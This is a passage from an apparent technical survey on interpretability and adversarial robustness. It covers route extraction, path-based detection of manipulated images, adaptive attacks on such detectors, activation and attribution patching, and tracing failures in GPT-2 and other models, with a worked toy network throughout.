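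The toy network can do this too. For a photograph with a very clear cow and some grass, at (2, 0.6), h1 is 2.6, h2 is zero because its sum is −0.2, and the score is 7.8. Removing x1 lowers h1 to 0.6 but raises h2 to 1.8. The score is then 5.4, so the answer is still "cow", but all of that score comes from the grass, and two thirds of it comes through h2, which was off for the full input. Keeping only x1 and h1 would also preserve the answer, with fewer units, but both reductions meet the requirement to give the same answer.

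Khakzar and colleagues wrote a deliberately bad extraction method to show how many dead neurons such a method can keep. At each step, it removed the neuron with the smallest non-zero contribution, so it never removed a dead one. They ran it on VGG-16 with 1,000 ImageNet photographs and kept 10% of the neurons. About 69% of those had been dead in the original run.

The figure was about 8% when the gates of Wang and colleagues started at 1, as in the original method. Starting the gates at random values led the search further from the original route. The objection therefore applies more to the objective than to Wang and colleagues' published routes, which stayed close to the active units because the gates started at 1.

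Khakzar and colleagues propose ranking neurons by their contribution to the output. A quick estimate is the size of

(activation of the neuron) × (gradient of the output with respect to it)

which requires one run of the network. A more careful version averages the gradient while the activation grows from zero to its actual value, and took 50 runs in their experiments. Either way, a dead neuron has a contribution of zero and never enters the route.

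To see what the routes contained, they searched for an image that maximised the network's output with only 2% of its neurons available. For a photograph of figs, the routes chosen by contribution produced images of figs. The routes chosen to preserve the output produced something like noise, except when the gates started at 1.

This makes the route a better explanation of the prediction, but the route still does not reveal fragility. At (1, 0.5), h1 contributes 4.5 and h2 contributes 1, so h2 again ranks last. Khakzar and colleagues also compute a "pathway gradient" by holding every unit outside the route at its original value. With h2 held at 0.5, the toy network's gradient is (3, 3) instead of (1, 9), which hides the sensitivity to grass just as removing h2 did.

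### Ranking channels by vulnerability

An analyst can also rank channels by how much an attack disturbs them, without extracting a route. *Interpreting and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks with Neuron Sensitivity* (2019) takes this approach, arguing that earlier work concentrated on pixels and paid little attention to the network's internal units. *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression* (2019) found a close connection between the sensitivity of hidden units and how well they correspond to concepts people recognise.

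One might expect channels with large filter weights to be the most vulnerable, because the norm of a filter's weights (its kernel) limits how far a change in the input patch can move a unit's sum. This norm is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, and a layer's norm sets the same kind of limit for a whole layer.

In the toy network, the norms of the weights into h1 and h2 are 1.41 and 3.16. Unit h2 has the larger norm and carries more of a change in the background. But a change in x1 moves both units by the same amount, and h1 then has more effect on the score. The norm gives only an upper limit on how far a perturbation of a given size can move a unit, and a particular perturbation may move it much less.

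Like a layer norm, it also changes when someone rescales the weights without changing any output. Multiplying each norm by the output weight avoids this and gives 4.2 for h1 and 6.3 for h2. In a deeper network, the gradient of the output with respect to the channel would replace the output weight.

Many image classifiers use batch normalisation, which rescales each channel after the filter and largely cancels the effect of the kernel's norm. A correlation between kernel norms and vulnerability therefore can't show that a large norm causes the failure, but it can help researchers choose which channels to examine first.

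### Scoring whole paths again

In *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026) return to whole paths to expose those that cancel within a unit. They move in a straight line from a baseline input, such as a blank image, to the actual input. At each point on the line, they multiply the rates of change along a path through the network, from input to output. Adding these products over the whole line gives the path's contribution. The contributions of all paths add up exactly to the difference in output between the two inputs.

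With (0, 0) as the baseline, the contributions in the toy network at (1, 0.5) are 3, 1.5, −2 and 3, the same as in the first table. The definition also applies to a pair of inputs, such as the earlier pair in which the grass disappears and the score falls from 5.5 to 3. The path x2 → h1 → y accounts for 1.5 of this loss and x2 → h2 → y for 1. The gradient at the starting point would assign two thirds of the loss to h2, so the main route of a perturbation can change as the perturbation grows.

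Calculating every contribution is still infeasible in a large network, so Liu and colleagues search for the k strongest paths. Their program builds paths one unit at a time. For each partial path, it calculates an upper bound on the contribution of any complete path that starts with it, and it always extends the partial path with the highest bound. Once a complete path's contribution is at least as large as every remaining bound, no remaining path can be stronger. The search handled a network with 12 layers of 128 neurons and about 10^28 paths on a laptop. Running time grew roughly in proportion to k in these tests, but this isn't guaranteed for every network.

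In a smaller network trained on MNIST, Liu and colleagues examined a neuron that was active on images of the digit 3 but contributed almost nothing to the score for 3. Many of its 16,384 paths to the output had strong effects, but the positive and negative effects nearly cancelled, as they do at h2. Ranking neurons by net contribution would drop this neuron from the route, even though a perturbation that changed only its positive or only its negative paths could have a large effect on the score.

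## Flagging manipulated inputs by the route they take

Lyu and colleagues found that an attacked image may reach its new class's output by an unusual route, so a program may be able to detect attacks without knowing the correct label. The program stores the routes of normal inputs for each class and extracts the route of every new input. It raises an alarm if the new route differs too much from the stored routes for the class the network predicts.

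Qiu and colleagues turn the overlap described in the previous section into a similarity score. If S is the set of connections in the input's effective path and P is the merged path of the predicted class, then

similarity = |S ∩ P| / |S|

The score divides by the size of S alone because P combines the routes of many images and is far larger than S. If the denominator also included the connections found only in P, the score would be close to zero for every input.

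Suppose a photograph's route has 200 connections, and 170 of them belong to the stored route for "cow", so its similarity is 0.85. To set a threshold, an analyst computes the similarity for 1,000 normal photographs that were not used to build the stored routes. If 50 of them score below 0.9, a threshold of 0.9 gives a false-alarm rate of 5%, and the first photograph is flagged.

When attacks are rare, most alarms are false. If 10 of 10,000 inputs are attacks, a detector that catches 80% of attacks at this threshold raises 8 true alarms and about 500 false ones. Researchers often summarise a detector by its AUC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen attacked input a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen normal one. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. It doesn't depend on how common attacks are, so it can be high even when most alarms are false.

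The similarity score can also miss an attack completely. The earlier attack on the toy network flips the answer to "not cow" but leaves the effective path x1 → h1 → y unchanged. A horse on thin grass, at (0.5, 0.2), scores 2.3 and has the same effective path, so the stored route for "not cow" contains both connections in that path. The attacked image therefore has a similarity of 1.

### Effective paths as an alarm

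In LeNet-5, almost all normal digits had a similarity of 1, while most attacked digits scored lower. For larger networks, Qiu and colleagues computed the similarity at every layer. They traced one route from the predicted class and another from the runner-up, which is often an attacked image's true class, then combined the results:

score = (weighted sum of predicted-class similarities) − (weighted sum of runner-up similarities)

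A low score triggers the alarm. The researchers fitted the weights on 10% of their attacked images and tested the detector on the rest.

Qiu and colleagues used six attacks. FGSM takes one gradient-based step, and BIM takes many small ones. DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack search for a small overall change, and JSMA alters only a few pixels. The sixth covers part of the image with a visible patch. On LeNet-5, the AUC ranged from 0.92 to 0.95. On ImageNet photographs, it was mostly 0.85 to 0.86 for AlexNet and 0.88 to 0.89 for ResNet-50, although BIM lowered it to 0.82. They attribute the lower figure to BIM's different effect on the runner-up's route.

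The detector also worked well on attacks not in its training data. A similar detector, built on the learned gates of Wang and colleagues, improved abruptly on targeted attacks, which aim for a particular wrong class, only once it was trained on them. For AlexNet, the gate-based detector uses 1,152 numbers per image, whereas the effective-path detector uses only two similarities per layer and so has less opportunity to overfit to one attack.

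Tracing only the last few layers gave nearly the same accuracy on most attacks. It took 0.43 seconds per image on AlexNet and 0.83 on ResNet-50, about 240 and 500 times faster than learning the gates. But if the last few layers are enough, we can learn little from the detector's success about the route through the rest of the network.

In *Ptolemy*, Gan, Qiu and colleagues (2020) designed hardware to make such checks fast enough to run on every input. In software, extracting a full route added about 15 times AlexNet's running time. A variant that selects units by their activations during the forward pass added 2% on the new hardware, with slightly lower accuracy.

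### Evolving paths that separate normal from abnormal

*Anomaly Detection Based on Critical Paths for Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses much thinner paths, with one unit per layer, and examines the units' activations instead of whether the units belong to a stored route. In the toy network, the input (1, 0.5) produces the activations (0.5, 0.5, 5.5) along the path x2 → h2 → y. For a convolutional layer, the method uses a channel's average activation.

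For each class and path, a one-class classifier learns what normal lists look like. It finds a centre a and radius R for a sphere that encloses most of the n training lists v₁, …, vₙ, by minimising

R² + (1/nν) · Σ ξᵢ, subject to |vᵢ − a|² ≤ R² + ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0

Each ξᵢ lets one list lie outside the sphere with a penalty, and the constant ν sets the size of that penalty. A mathematical transformation called a kernel lets the boundary take other shapes in the original space. New inputs that fall too far from the normal data count as anomalies.

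To choose a path, the program starts with random units and repeatedly replaces one of them with another from the same layer. It keeps the replacement if the new path catches more anomalies from a sample set, with the threshold set so that 95% of normal inputs pass. After up to 5,000 mutations, it stores the best path. It repeats the search to obtain 21 paths per class and uses their majority vote to decide whether a new input is normal. The units on a path need not influence one another strongly, so a path that helps detect anomalies does not necessarily carry the prediction.

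Zhao and colleagues tested five networks on adversarial images, on noise and on out-of-distribution images, which come from a different source than the training data. They also retested effective paths in two ways. In the first, they used the similarity score. In the second, they drew 21 single-unit paths at random from the stored routes and applied the new classifier and vote to them. The table shows the average share of anomalies caught when 5% of normal inputs trigger an alarm.

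| Anomaly | Effective paths, similarity score | Random units from effective paths, new classifier | Evolved paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, five attacks | 62% | 70% | 89% |
| Out-of-distribution images | 61% | 92% | 99% |
| Gaussian and uniform noise | 73% | 100% | 100% |
| Fooling images | 2% | 100% | 99.8% |

Fooling images show nothing recognisable but are evolved until the network classifies them confidently. The similarity score fails on them because their effective paths resemble those of normal images. Except on adversarial images, randomly drawn units do almost as well as evolved ones, so most of the improvement comes from using activations and a new classifier.

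Detection was weaker for some attacks than the averages suggest. On a ResNet-20 trained to read house numbers, the evolved paths caught 100% of FGSM images but only 59% of DeepFool images. They caught more attacked images than any of five established detectors in 15 of the 25 combinations of network and attack.

The search for paths requires anomalies, even though the one-class classifier needs only normal data. The 89% in the table comes from paths chosen with samples of all five attacks. When Zhao and colleagues chose paths with FGSM samples alone, the detector caught an average of 66% of samples from the other four attacks, compared with 86% when they used all five. With units drawn at random from effective paths, a choice that requires no anomalies, it caught 65% of the same four, so evolving paths against a single attack gave almost no advantage against the others.

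Unfamiliar photographs gave better results. On networks trained on CIFAR-10, a detector using paths chosen with TinyImageNet photographs caught about 99% of images from two collections of scenes and 91% of images of house numbers. The detector also caught most attacks on these networks nearly as well with paths chosen using out-of-distribution images as with paths chosen using attacks, though a few results were much worse. An analyst can't know in advance which of these results a new kind of anomaly will resemble.

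### Classifying a graph of the whole run

*NeuroTrace* (Ben Hmida, Khan and colleagues, 2026) records a larger part of the computation. It turns each run into an inference provenance graph, whose nodes are the channels or neurons with activations above a threshold. Each node stores the average, size and sparsity of its activations, and the edges store weights. Selecting units by activation alone can produce misleading explanations, as noted earlier, but a detector only needs the graphs of normal and attacked runs to differ.

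The method trains a graph neural network, which combines information from neighbouring nodes, to distinguish normal from attacked runs, using labelled examples of both. It does not compare graphs with a stored class route. The published dataset covers two malware detectors and a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10. Image graphs average about 2,330 nodes and 109,000 edges.

When Ben Hmida and colleagues trained and tested the detector on the same attack, it classified 96.8% to 99.0% of the images correctly, depending on which of the six attacks they used. With 1% false alarms, it caught 89% to 99% of the attacked images. Training on all six attacks together raised accuracy to at least 99.75%. They tested one attack on each malware detector, and the graphs separated perfectly.

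They also split the attacks by whether the attacker needs access to the network's gradients. Detectors trained on one kind and tested on the other were 96.7% to 100% accurate. This is the study's best evidence that the detector works on unseen attacks, but the percentages are consistent with test sets of only 30 normal and 30 attacked images, in which case one mistake would change the accuracy by 1.7 points.

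The study compared NeuroTrace with only one other detector, CIGA, which also uses graphs. NeuroTrace caught 98.3% to 99.75% of attacked images, depending on the attack, while CIGA caught 90.0% to 99.5%. NeuroTrace had an advantage because it learned from attacked images, whereas CIGA uses one-class classifiers. The attacks could also change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, almost ten times the common limit of 8/255, and such large changes may be easier to detect.

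The speed is also uncertain. The paper reports 15 to 25 milliseconds per CIFAR-10 image in one place, but 16 to 21 seconds in its table of measurements.

### When the attacker knows the detector

All these results come from attacks that try to fool only the classifier. Someone who knows about the detector can search for a change δ that defeats both, by maximising

(classification loss at x + δ) − λ · (detector's alarm score at x + δ)

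within the allowed size of change, where λ sets how much weight evasion receives. Researchers call this an adaptive attack. Methods that rank connections have no useful gradient for the second term, so the attacker replaces the ranking with a smooth approximation.

Theory gives a reason to expect such attacks to succeed. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that a detector that works against every change up to size ε could be turned into a classifier that is robust to every change up to ε/2. Given a possibly attacked input, the classifier searches within distance ε/2 for any input that the detector accepts, and returns the network's answer for it. The search always finds one, because the clean original lies within that distance. Whatever it finds lies within ε of the original, so the detector would have rejected it if the network's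 answer were wrong.

The search is far too slow for practical use, but it is a good way to test whether a detector's claimed robustness is plausible. Tramèr applied this test to 14 published detectors and found that the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any then known, so those claims were probably too strong.

Experiments support this. *Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) tested direct attacks on four detectors, two based on the network's outputs and two on its internal features. On three image datasets, 97% to 100% of the successful attacks escaped detection. The paper then trained a second network to check the first one's answers, using attacks aimed at both. With about 5% false alarms, 51% to 58% of attacks still escaped when the attacker could change every pixel slightly. When the limit was on the total Euclidean length of the change instead,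 about 95% escaped on two of the datasets and 38% on the third.

The graph-based detector in *GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026), which compresses features from four stages of a network into four linked nodes, also made many errors under attacks aimed at both classifier and detector. Its average AUC was 0.877, and it judged 71% of inputs correctly at a fixed threshold. These figures do not directly estimate how well NeuroTrace would do, because the detector had been adapted from one network to another and the attacks were smaller.

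Of the route-based studies above, only Gan and colleagues' includes an adaptive attack. They altered an image until its activations resembled those of a normal image from another class. Detection became less accurate as the attack matched activations in more layers, but they report that detection remained effective.

That attack was harder to carry out than necessary, because an attacker doesn't have to match every activation to evade a detector that checks only which units lie on the route. Gan and colleagues also tried only five target images for each attack and kept the closest match. An attack on the similarity score itself might do better. Qiu and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues report results only for attacks on the classifier, and Ben Hmida and colleagues state that they did not test adaptive attacks. The high detection rates of all three methods therefore apply to attackers who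 don't try to evade the detector.

### Rare inputs take unusual routes too

An input can take an unusual route without having been manipulated. Suppose the toy network's stored route for "cow" comes only from close-up photographs and contains just x1 → h1 → y. A photograph of a distant cow in a lush meadow, at (0.5, 1), scores 9.5, and the network correctly answers "cow". But h2 supplies 5 of the 9.5, so the effective path is x2 → h2 → y, and its similarity to the stored route is zero. The detector flags this photograph, which nobody manipulated, but accepts the attacked one described earlier. The alarm does show that the network relies on grass.

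A fixed false-alarm rate also does not show which inputs trigger the alarms. If 2% of a class's photographs show cows indoors, a detector could flag all of them and still keep the class's false-alarm rate at 5%. Zhao and colleagues set a separate threshold for each class, but this does not prevent the problem because the rare group lies within a class.

Storing more connections would cover more of these cases, but it also makes the stored routes of different classes overlap more. In Gan and colleagues' tests, raising θ, the share of each unit's value that the route must account for, from 0.1 to 0.5 increased the detector's accuracy score from 0.86 to 0.94. Raising it to 0.9 lowered the score to 0.91 because of this overlap.

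## Testing a component by swapping its activations

A unit can change every time the answer changes and still have no influence on it. Suppose the toy network had a third hidden unit that responds strongly to grass but has a weight of zero into the output. Its activation would fall whenever the grass faded, so a detector could use it, but changing it would not alter the score. The channel at the end of the trace in the panda photograph may also have no influence on the answer.

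Activation patching tests for such an influence by changing one activation and recomputing only what comes after it. *PatchLens* (2026) explains the procedure with two prompts and three runs. The first run processes "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saves the activations. The second processes "The Colosseum is in" and produces "Rome". The third repeats the second but replaces the activation at one layer and position with the value saved from the first. If the output moves towards "Paris", that activation carries information that distinguishes the two prompts.

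### The indirect effect

The size of this shift is the activation's indirect effect. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write it as

IE = m(x, with a replaced by a′) − m(x)

where m is a number computed from the output, a is the activation on input x, and a′ is its value on the other input. The term comes from causal mediation analysis, a statistical method for separating the ways in which a cause produces its effect. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), which applied the method to gender bias in language models, illustrates it with a drug that acts on patients directly and also affects whether they take aspirin. Whatever the drug does by way of the aspirin is an indirect effect, and the aspirin is the mediator. In a network, the input takes the place of the drug and a unit takes the place of the aspirin.

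Suppose the grass in the toy network's photograph fades, so that x2 falls from 0.5 to 0.3 while x1 stays at 1. The score falls from 5.5 to 3.9.

| Run | h1 | h2 | y | Effect of the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, (1, 0.5) | 1.5 | 0.5 | 5.5 | |
| Clean, with perturbed h1 inserted | 1.3 | 0.5 | 4.9 | −0.6 |
| Clean, with perturbed h2 inserted | 1.5 | 0 | 4.5 | −1.0 |
| Perturbed, (1, 0.3) | 1.3 | 0 | 3.9 | |
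| Perturbed, with clean h1 restored | 1.5 | 0 | 4.5 | +0.6 |
| Perturbed, with clean h2 restored | 1.3 | 0.5 | 4.9 | +1.0 |

Unit h2 accounts for 1.0 of the 1.6 fall, although the earlier methods ranked it last by contribution to the prediction. The effects of h1 and h2 add up to the whole fall because y is a weighted sum of the two.

For language models, m is usually the difference between two logits, the scores that the model converts into probabilities for the next token. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer this difference to a probability because a component that adds 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. They also advise checking each logit separately, because a swap that only damages the model may lower the wrong answer's logit and so look like a recovery.

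### Restoring and inserting give different answers

The table contains two experiments. Inserting a perturbed value into the clean run tests whether the clean value is necessary for the network's original behaviour. Restoring a clean value in the perturbed run tests whether that value is enough to bring the behaviour back.

In the toy network, the two experiments give the same result for the score but different results for the answer. With the threshold at 5, inserting either perturbed value flips "cow" to "not cow", while restoring either clean value leaves the answer wrong. An analyst who looked only at answers would find both units by inserting and neither by restoring. Heimersheim and Nanda compare this to an AND gate, where the output needs both parts. In an OR gate, either part is enough, so restoring finds both and inserting finds neither.

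Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, measured the gap between the two experiments in GPT-2 Small. They used the indirect object identification task, in which the model completes sentences such as "Anna and Tom met for lunch. Anna handed a cup to", where the answer is "Tom". On average over 1,000 pairs, restoring head 9.9 (layer 9, head 9, both counted from zero) raised the logit difference by 2.58, but inserting its perturbed value lowered it by only 0.29. Heads that detect a repeated name showed the opposite pattern. Restoring them alone had almost no effect, because the later heads that use their information were still computing from the perturbed input.

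The difference between the two results is an interaction, meaning that the head's effect depends on what the rest of the model computes. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that this interaction is zero if the remaining computation is linear between the two runs, as in the toy network. Otherwise, it tends to be small when the inputs are similar. On a grammar task whose input pairs differed by one word, the two experiments ranked GPT-2 Small's heads almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.996. On an indirect-object task in GPT-2 Medium, where the pairs were less closely matched, the correlation was 0.15. A ranking of heads therefore needs to be reported with the direction of the swap and the input pairs used.

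Swapping one unit at a time also can't show whether its measured effect would stay the same if another part of the network changed. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) tests this by changing an upstream head and remeasuring a downstream head's effect, with the downstream head forced to produce the same two outputs as before. In the toy network, swapping h2 lowers y by the same 1.0 whether h1 is 1.5 or 1.3. For one well-studied connection in GPT-2 Small's indirect-object circuit, the effect changed by only 2.6% in the median run, a result the paper treats as exploratory. The small change is compatible with the large interaction at head 9.9, because the test changed a single upstream head, whereas the comparison of restoring and inserting changes the whole input.

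### Estimating every effect at once

Each swap requires its own run. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations that one could swap on a single prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. Attribution patching replaces the runs with an estimate:

estimated IE = (a′ − a) · (gradient of m with respect to a)

Two forward passes give a and a′ for every unit, and one backward pass gives all the gradients, so the number of passes does not depend on how many units the network has.

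For h1 and h2 the estimates are exact, since 3 × (−0.2) = −0.6 and 2 × (−0.5) = −1.0. The estimate is wrong if the analyst instead swaps the sum that enters h2's ReLU. That sum falls from 0.5 to −0.1, so the estimate is 2 × (−0.6) = −1.2. The true effect is −1.0, because h2 stays at 0 as the sum falls from 0 to −0.1. The error is larger when the analyst estimates the effect of restoring the sum in the perturbed run. The sum is negative there, so the gradient is zero and attribution patching gives an effect of 0, while the true effect is +1.0.

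Kramár and colleagues found the same failure in attention. When a head already attends almost entirely to one token, its attention weights barely respond to small changes, so the gradient can miss the effect of a large one. They correct this by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the later layers. Another failure occurs when a unit's direct effect nearly cancels its effect through later layers. If these are 3.0 and −2.8, the true total is 0.2, but overestimating the size of the second by 7% reduces the estimated total to 0.004.

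Both failures can hide an important unit. The usual safeguard is to test the highest-ranked units with real swaps, which removes false alarms but does not recover units that the estimate ranked too low. In the indirect-object task, for example, head 4.11 in GPT-2 had the seventh-largest true effect, but attribution patching underestimated that effect 4.4-fold and ranked the head 27th (Zhang and Wang, 2026, *When Attribution Patching Lies*).

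Integrated gradients reduce the error by averaging the gradient at several points between a and a′:

estimated IE = (a′ − a) · (average gradient on the way from a to a′)

From 0.5 to −0.1, the gradient is 2 for five sixths of the distance and 0 for the rest. The average gradient is 1.67, and multiplying it by the change of −0.6 gives the correct value, −1.0. Averaging over ten evenly spaced points gives −0.96. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) places each point at the middle of its step rather than the end. For smooth functions, this makes the error shrink with the square of the number of steps, without extra computation.

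The averaging has to be repeated for units that depend on one another, so it takes a lot of compute in deep models. Zhang and Wang estimate that averaging over ten points for all the heads in a model with 8 billion parameters takes about 25 days of GPU time per task. Their alternative uses less compute. It adds a correction, ½·δᵀHδ, for how fast the gradient is changing, where δ is a′ − a and H is the matrix of second derivatives. They can also split the swap into several smaller steps and correct each one. The table gives the average error on the five heads or other components with the largest true effects, as a share of the range of true effects.

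| Model and task | Attribution patching | Corrected, one step | Corrected, five steps | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect objects | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Pythia-410M, indirect objects | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect objects | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | – |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |

In Pythia, the swap was so large that a single correction overshot. On factual prompts, no method came close to the real effects. Integrated gradients should approach the true effect as the number of steps grows, so an error of 40% means either that ten steps are far too few for these prompts or that something besides curvature contributes. The one-step correction also depends on smooth functions, so it would do nothing for the toy network, where the second derivative of ReLU is zero on both sides of the kink.

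One can also keep the formula and correct its estimates by measuring some of their errors. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that many units' errors on a prompt have the same sign, so they actually swapped the activations of a small sample of units and shifted the remaining estimates by the sample's median error. On Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time to swap the highest-ranked units. Each unit's errors also recur from prompt to prompt. On factual prompts, corrections learned from earlier prompts removed 75% to 79% of the error in units' average effects.

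### From units to connections and paths

Replacing a unit's output changes the input to every later unit that receives it. To find which of these connections matter, an analyst can send the replaced value along one connection and the original value along the others. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) estimates the effect of every connection with the same gradient formula, still using two forward passes and one backward pass.

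Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extend the swap to whole paths. Their starting point is a network with two blocks, f and g, each of which adds its output to a running total, as the blocks of a transformer do. Writing out the network in full gives each path its own copy of the input:

y = x₀ + f(x₁) + g(x₂ + f(x₃))

To test one path, the analyst puts the perturbed input into that copy alone. Suppose f doubles its input, g(a) = ReLU(a − 1), and the input falls from 1 to 0. The output then falls from 5 to 0.

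| Path that receives the perturbed input | y | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| x → y | 4 | −1 |
| x → f → y | 3 | −2 |
| x → g → y | 4 | −1 |
| x → f → g → y | 3 | −2 |
| All four | 0 | −5 |

Swapping the whole output of f lowers y by 4, and path patching splits this into a drop of 2 through the direct path to the output and a drop of 2 through g. The four path effects add up to −6 instead of −5 because g reaches zero before both of its inputs have fallen all the way. Measuring paths one by one therefore does not show exactly what happens when several change together.

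*How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) uses this method on a task in which GPT-2 must predict an end year later than a given start year. The swapped input has a start year ending in 01, so a component that normally favours years after the start now also favours years that are too early. If the analyst sends this change only along the path from the layer 10 MLP block to the output, any resulting error comes from that block and not from later components that use its output.

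Path patching can also show that an explanation is incomplete. In text where "Nathan" has appeared before, a language model that reads "N" can predict the rest of the name. The standard account is that one attention head marks each token with the token before it, and a later head finds the mark that matches the current token. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested this account in a model with two attention layers. They kept the original input on the paths it describes and replaced the input to all other paths. The paths they kept accounted for 28% of what the later heads contributed to the model's predictions. Including further paths through the first layer raised the figure to 49%.

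Some methods with this name do not isolate a path. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) perturbs one head and measures the effect that reaches the output through a second head, but lets all the components between them respond. A high score therefore does not show that the two heads communicate directly.

### Direct contributions to the output score

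The part of a unit's effect that goes straight to the output is cheap to compute. A transformer obtains its logits by multiplying the final residual stream by a matrix, and the stream is a sum of everything the components have added. García-Carrasco and colleagues write the contribution of a head with output h to the logit of token k as

logit attribution = W[k] · h

where W[k] is the column of the matrix that belongs to that token. The final layer normalisation complicates this slightly, so they approximate it as linear. Subtracting the attributions for two tokens gives the head's contribution to a logit difference. One ordinary run is enough to compute this for every head, with no comparison input.

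Logit attribution omits any effect a unit has through later units. In the two-block example, it gives f a contribution of 2 at the clean input, half the effect measured by swapping f's output. A head that only passes information to another head can have an attribution of zero and still be essential.

*Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) separates a component's direct effect on the model's output from its effect through later layers for an input pair. It measures the direct effect by swapping the component's output only in the residual stream just before the final normalisation, after all other components have run. Subtracting the direct effect from the effect of an ordinary swap gives the effect through later layers.

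### Heads, neurons or features

All these methods require the analyst to choose what kind of unit to test. Attention heads are few enough (144 in GPT-2 Small) to test each one with a real swap. But a head may have several functions, and finding the head does not reveal which function went wrong. Single neurons are far more numerous, and most respond to a mixture of unrelated things.

Sparse autoencoders offer a third choice. For an activation vector x, such an autoencoder finds

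x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε

Each v is a fixed direction, called a feature, and its coefficient f measures how strongly the feature is present. Training keeps most coefficients at zero for any given input. The term b is the same for every input, and ε is the part the features don't reconstruct. An analyst can swap a coefficient like any other activation.

Marks and colleagues trained autoencoders for every layer of Pythia-70M, with 64 times as many features as the activation vector has entries. They used the features to study how the model makes verbs agree with their subjects. Human raters found the features much easier to interpret than neurons. Fewer than 100 features and error terms preserved most of the model's performance when everything else was held at its average, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to preserve half the performance.

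Part of this advantage comes from the error terms, which contained 1% to 15% of the variance in the activations. Each error term counts as a single unit even though it is a whole vector, so the comparison with neurons isn't quite fair. Leaving out the error terms in the residual stream severely disrupted the model. The circuit that Marks and colleagues examined by hand was for verbs separated from their subject by a relative clause. It had 86 units and preserved only 21% of the model's performance.

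A small error term can also carry much of a perturbation. Suppose an autoencoder for the toy network's hidden layer reconstructs h1 perfectly and leaves h2 in the error term. At (1, 0.5), the error term makes up only 10% of the activations' squared length (0.5² out of 1.5² + 0.5²). Yet when the grass fades, the score falls by 1.6, and the error term accounts for 1.0 of that. Analysts therefore need to measure the indirect effects of error terms as well as features.

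### A complete example: the wrong letter in an acronym

In their study of acronyms, García-Carrasco and colleagues combined swaps and logit attribution to trace a failure from start to finish. They gave GPT-2 Small three words and the first two letters of their acronym, as in "The Chief Executive Officer (CE", where the next token should be "O". They used only nouns that the model represents as a single token, so that the positions stayed aligned. The metric was the logit of the correct letter minus the highest logit among the other capital letters.

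To find the circuit, they replaced the third word with another noun and inserted each head's resulting output into the original run, one head at a time. Heads 8.11, 9.9 and 10.10 caused the largest drops. Further experiments suggested that these heads attend to the third word and copy its capital letter.

They then searched for third words that made the model fail. A gradient can show how to change a word's embedding to increase the error, but the changed embedding rarely matches a real word. So at each step, the search found the nearest real noun, computed the gradient there and used it to move the embedding. The search continued until it had produced 1,000 failing acronyms. Among these, the share of third words beginning with A had risen by about six times its value in the original data, and the share beginning with S by about three times.

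Finally, computing each head's logit attribution on the failing inputs identified 10.10 as the head that pushed the prediction towards Q. For words beginning with A, heads 8.11 and 9.9 also pushed against the correct letter, but much less strongly.

The search replaced the whole third word and set no limit on how far the replacement could be from the original, so the inputs are task failures rather than adversarial examples in the strict sense. The correct letter can also change with the word, so the failing inputs have no matched clean runs. This may be why the last step relied on logit attribution, which shows what head 10.10 writes to the output but not whether correcting it would correct the answer. A direct test would be to copy head 10.10's output from a run where the model correctly completes an acronym ending in A into a run where it fails to, and check whether it then predicts A.

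The first step also leaves a gap, because inserting activations can underrate a head when other heads can do the same work. This happened with head 9.9 in the indirect-object task, and the acronym test might have missed other heads that matter. The study is best read as a demonstration of the method, since it used a 2019 model with 117 million parameters and a task with 26 possible answers, and its experiments ran on a laptop's graphics card.

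## Tracing failures in language models

Rewording a question without changing its answer provides a matched clean run, which the failing acronyms lacked. Han and colleagues built 677 pairs this way from GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic problems. They swapped the characters' names in 341 pairs and changed the number format in the other 336, for example from "$5" to "5 dollars".

Three models answered both versions. A pair counts as a flip if the model solves the original and fails the reworded version.

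| Model | Flips, all pairs | Names swapped | Numbers reformatted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 45.1% | 27.3% | 63.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 33.5% | 23.5% | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.8% | 18.2% | 39.6% |

These are shares of all pairs, including problems that a model failed in both versions, so the share is higher among the problems it originally solved. They also leave out answers that went from wrong to correct, so accuracy may have fallen by less than the table suggests.

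### Reading the prediction at every layer

The logit lens takes the final step of a transformer, which turns the residual stream into a prediction, and applies it at an earlier layer:

p = softmax(W · h)

Here h is the vector at the chosen layer, W is the model's output matrix, and softmax turns the resulting logits into probabilities. The result is roughly what the model would predict if it skipped the remaining layers.

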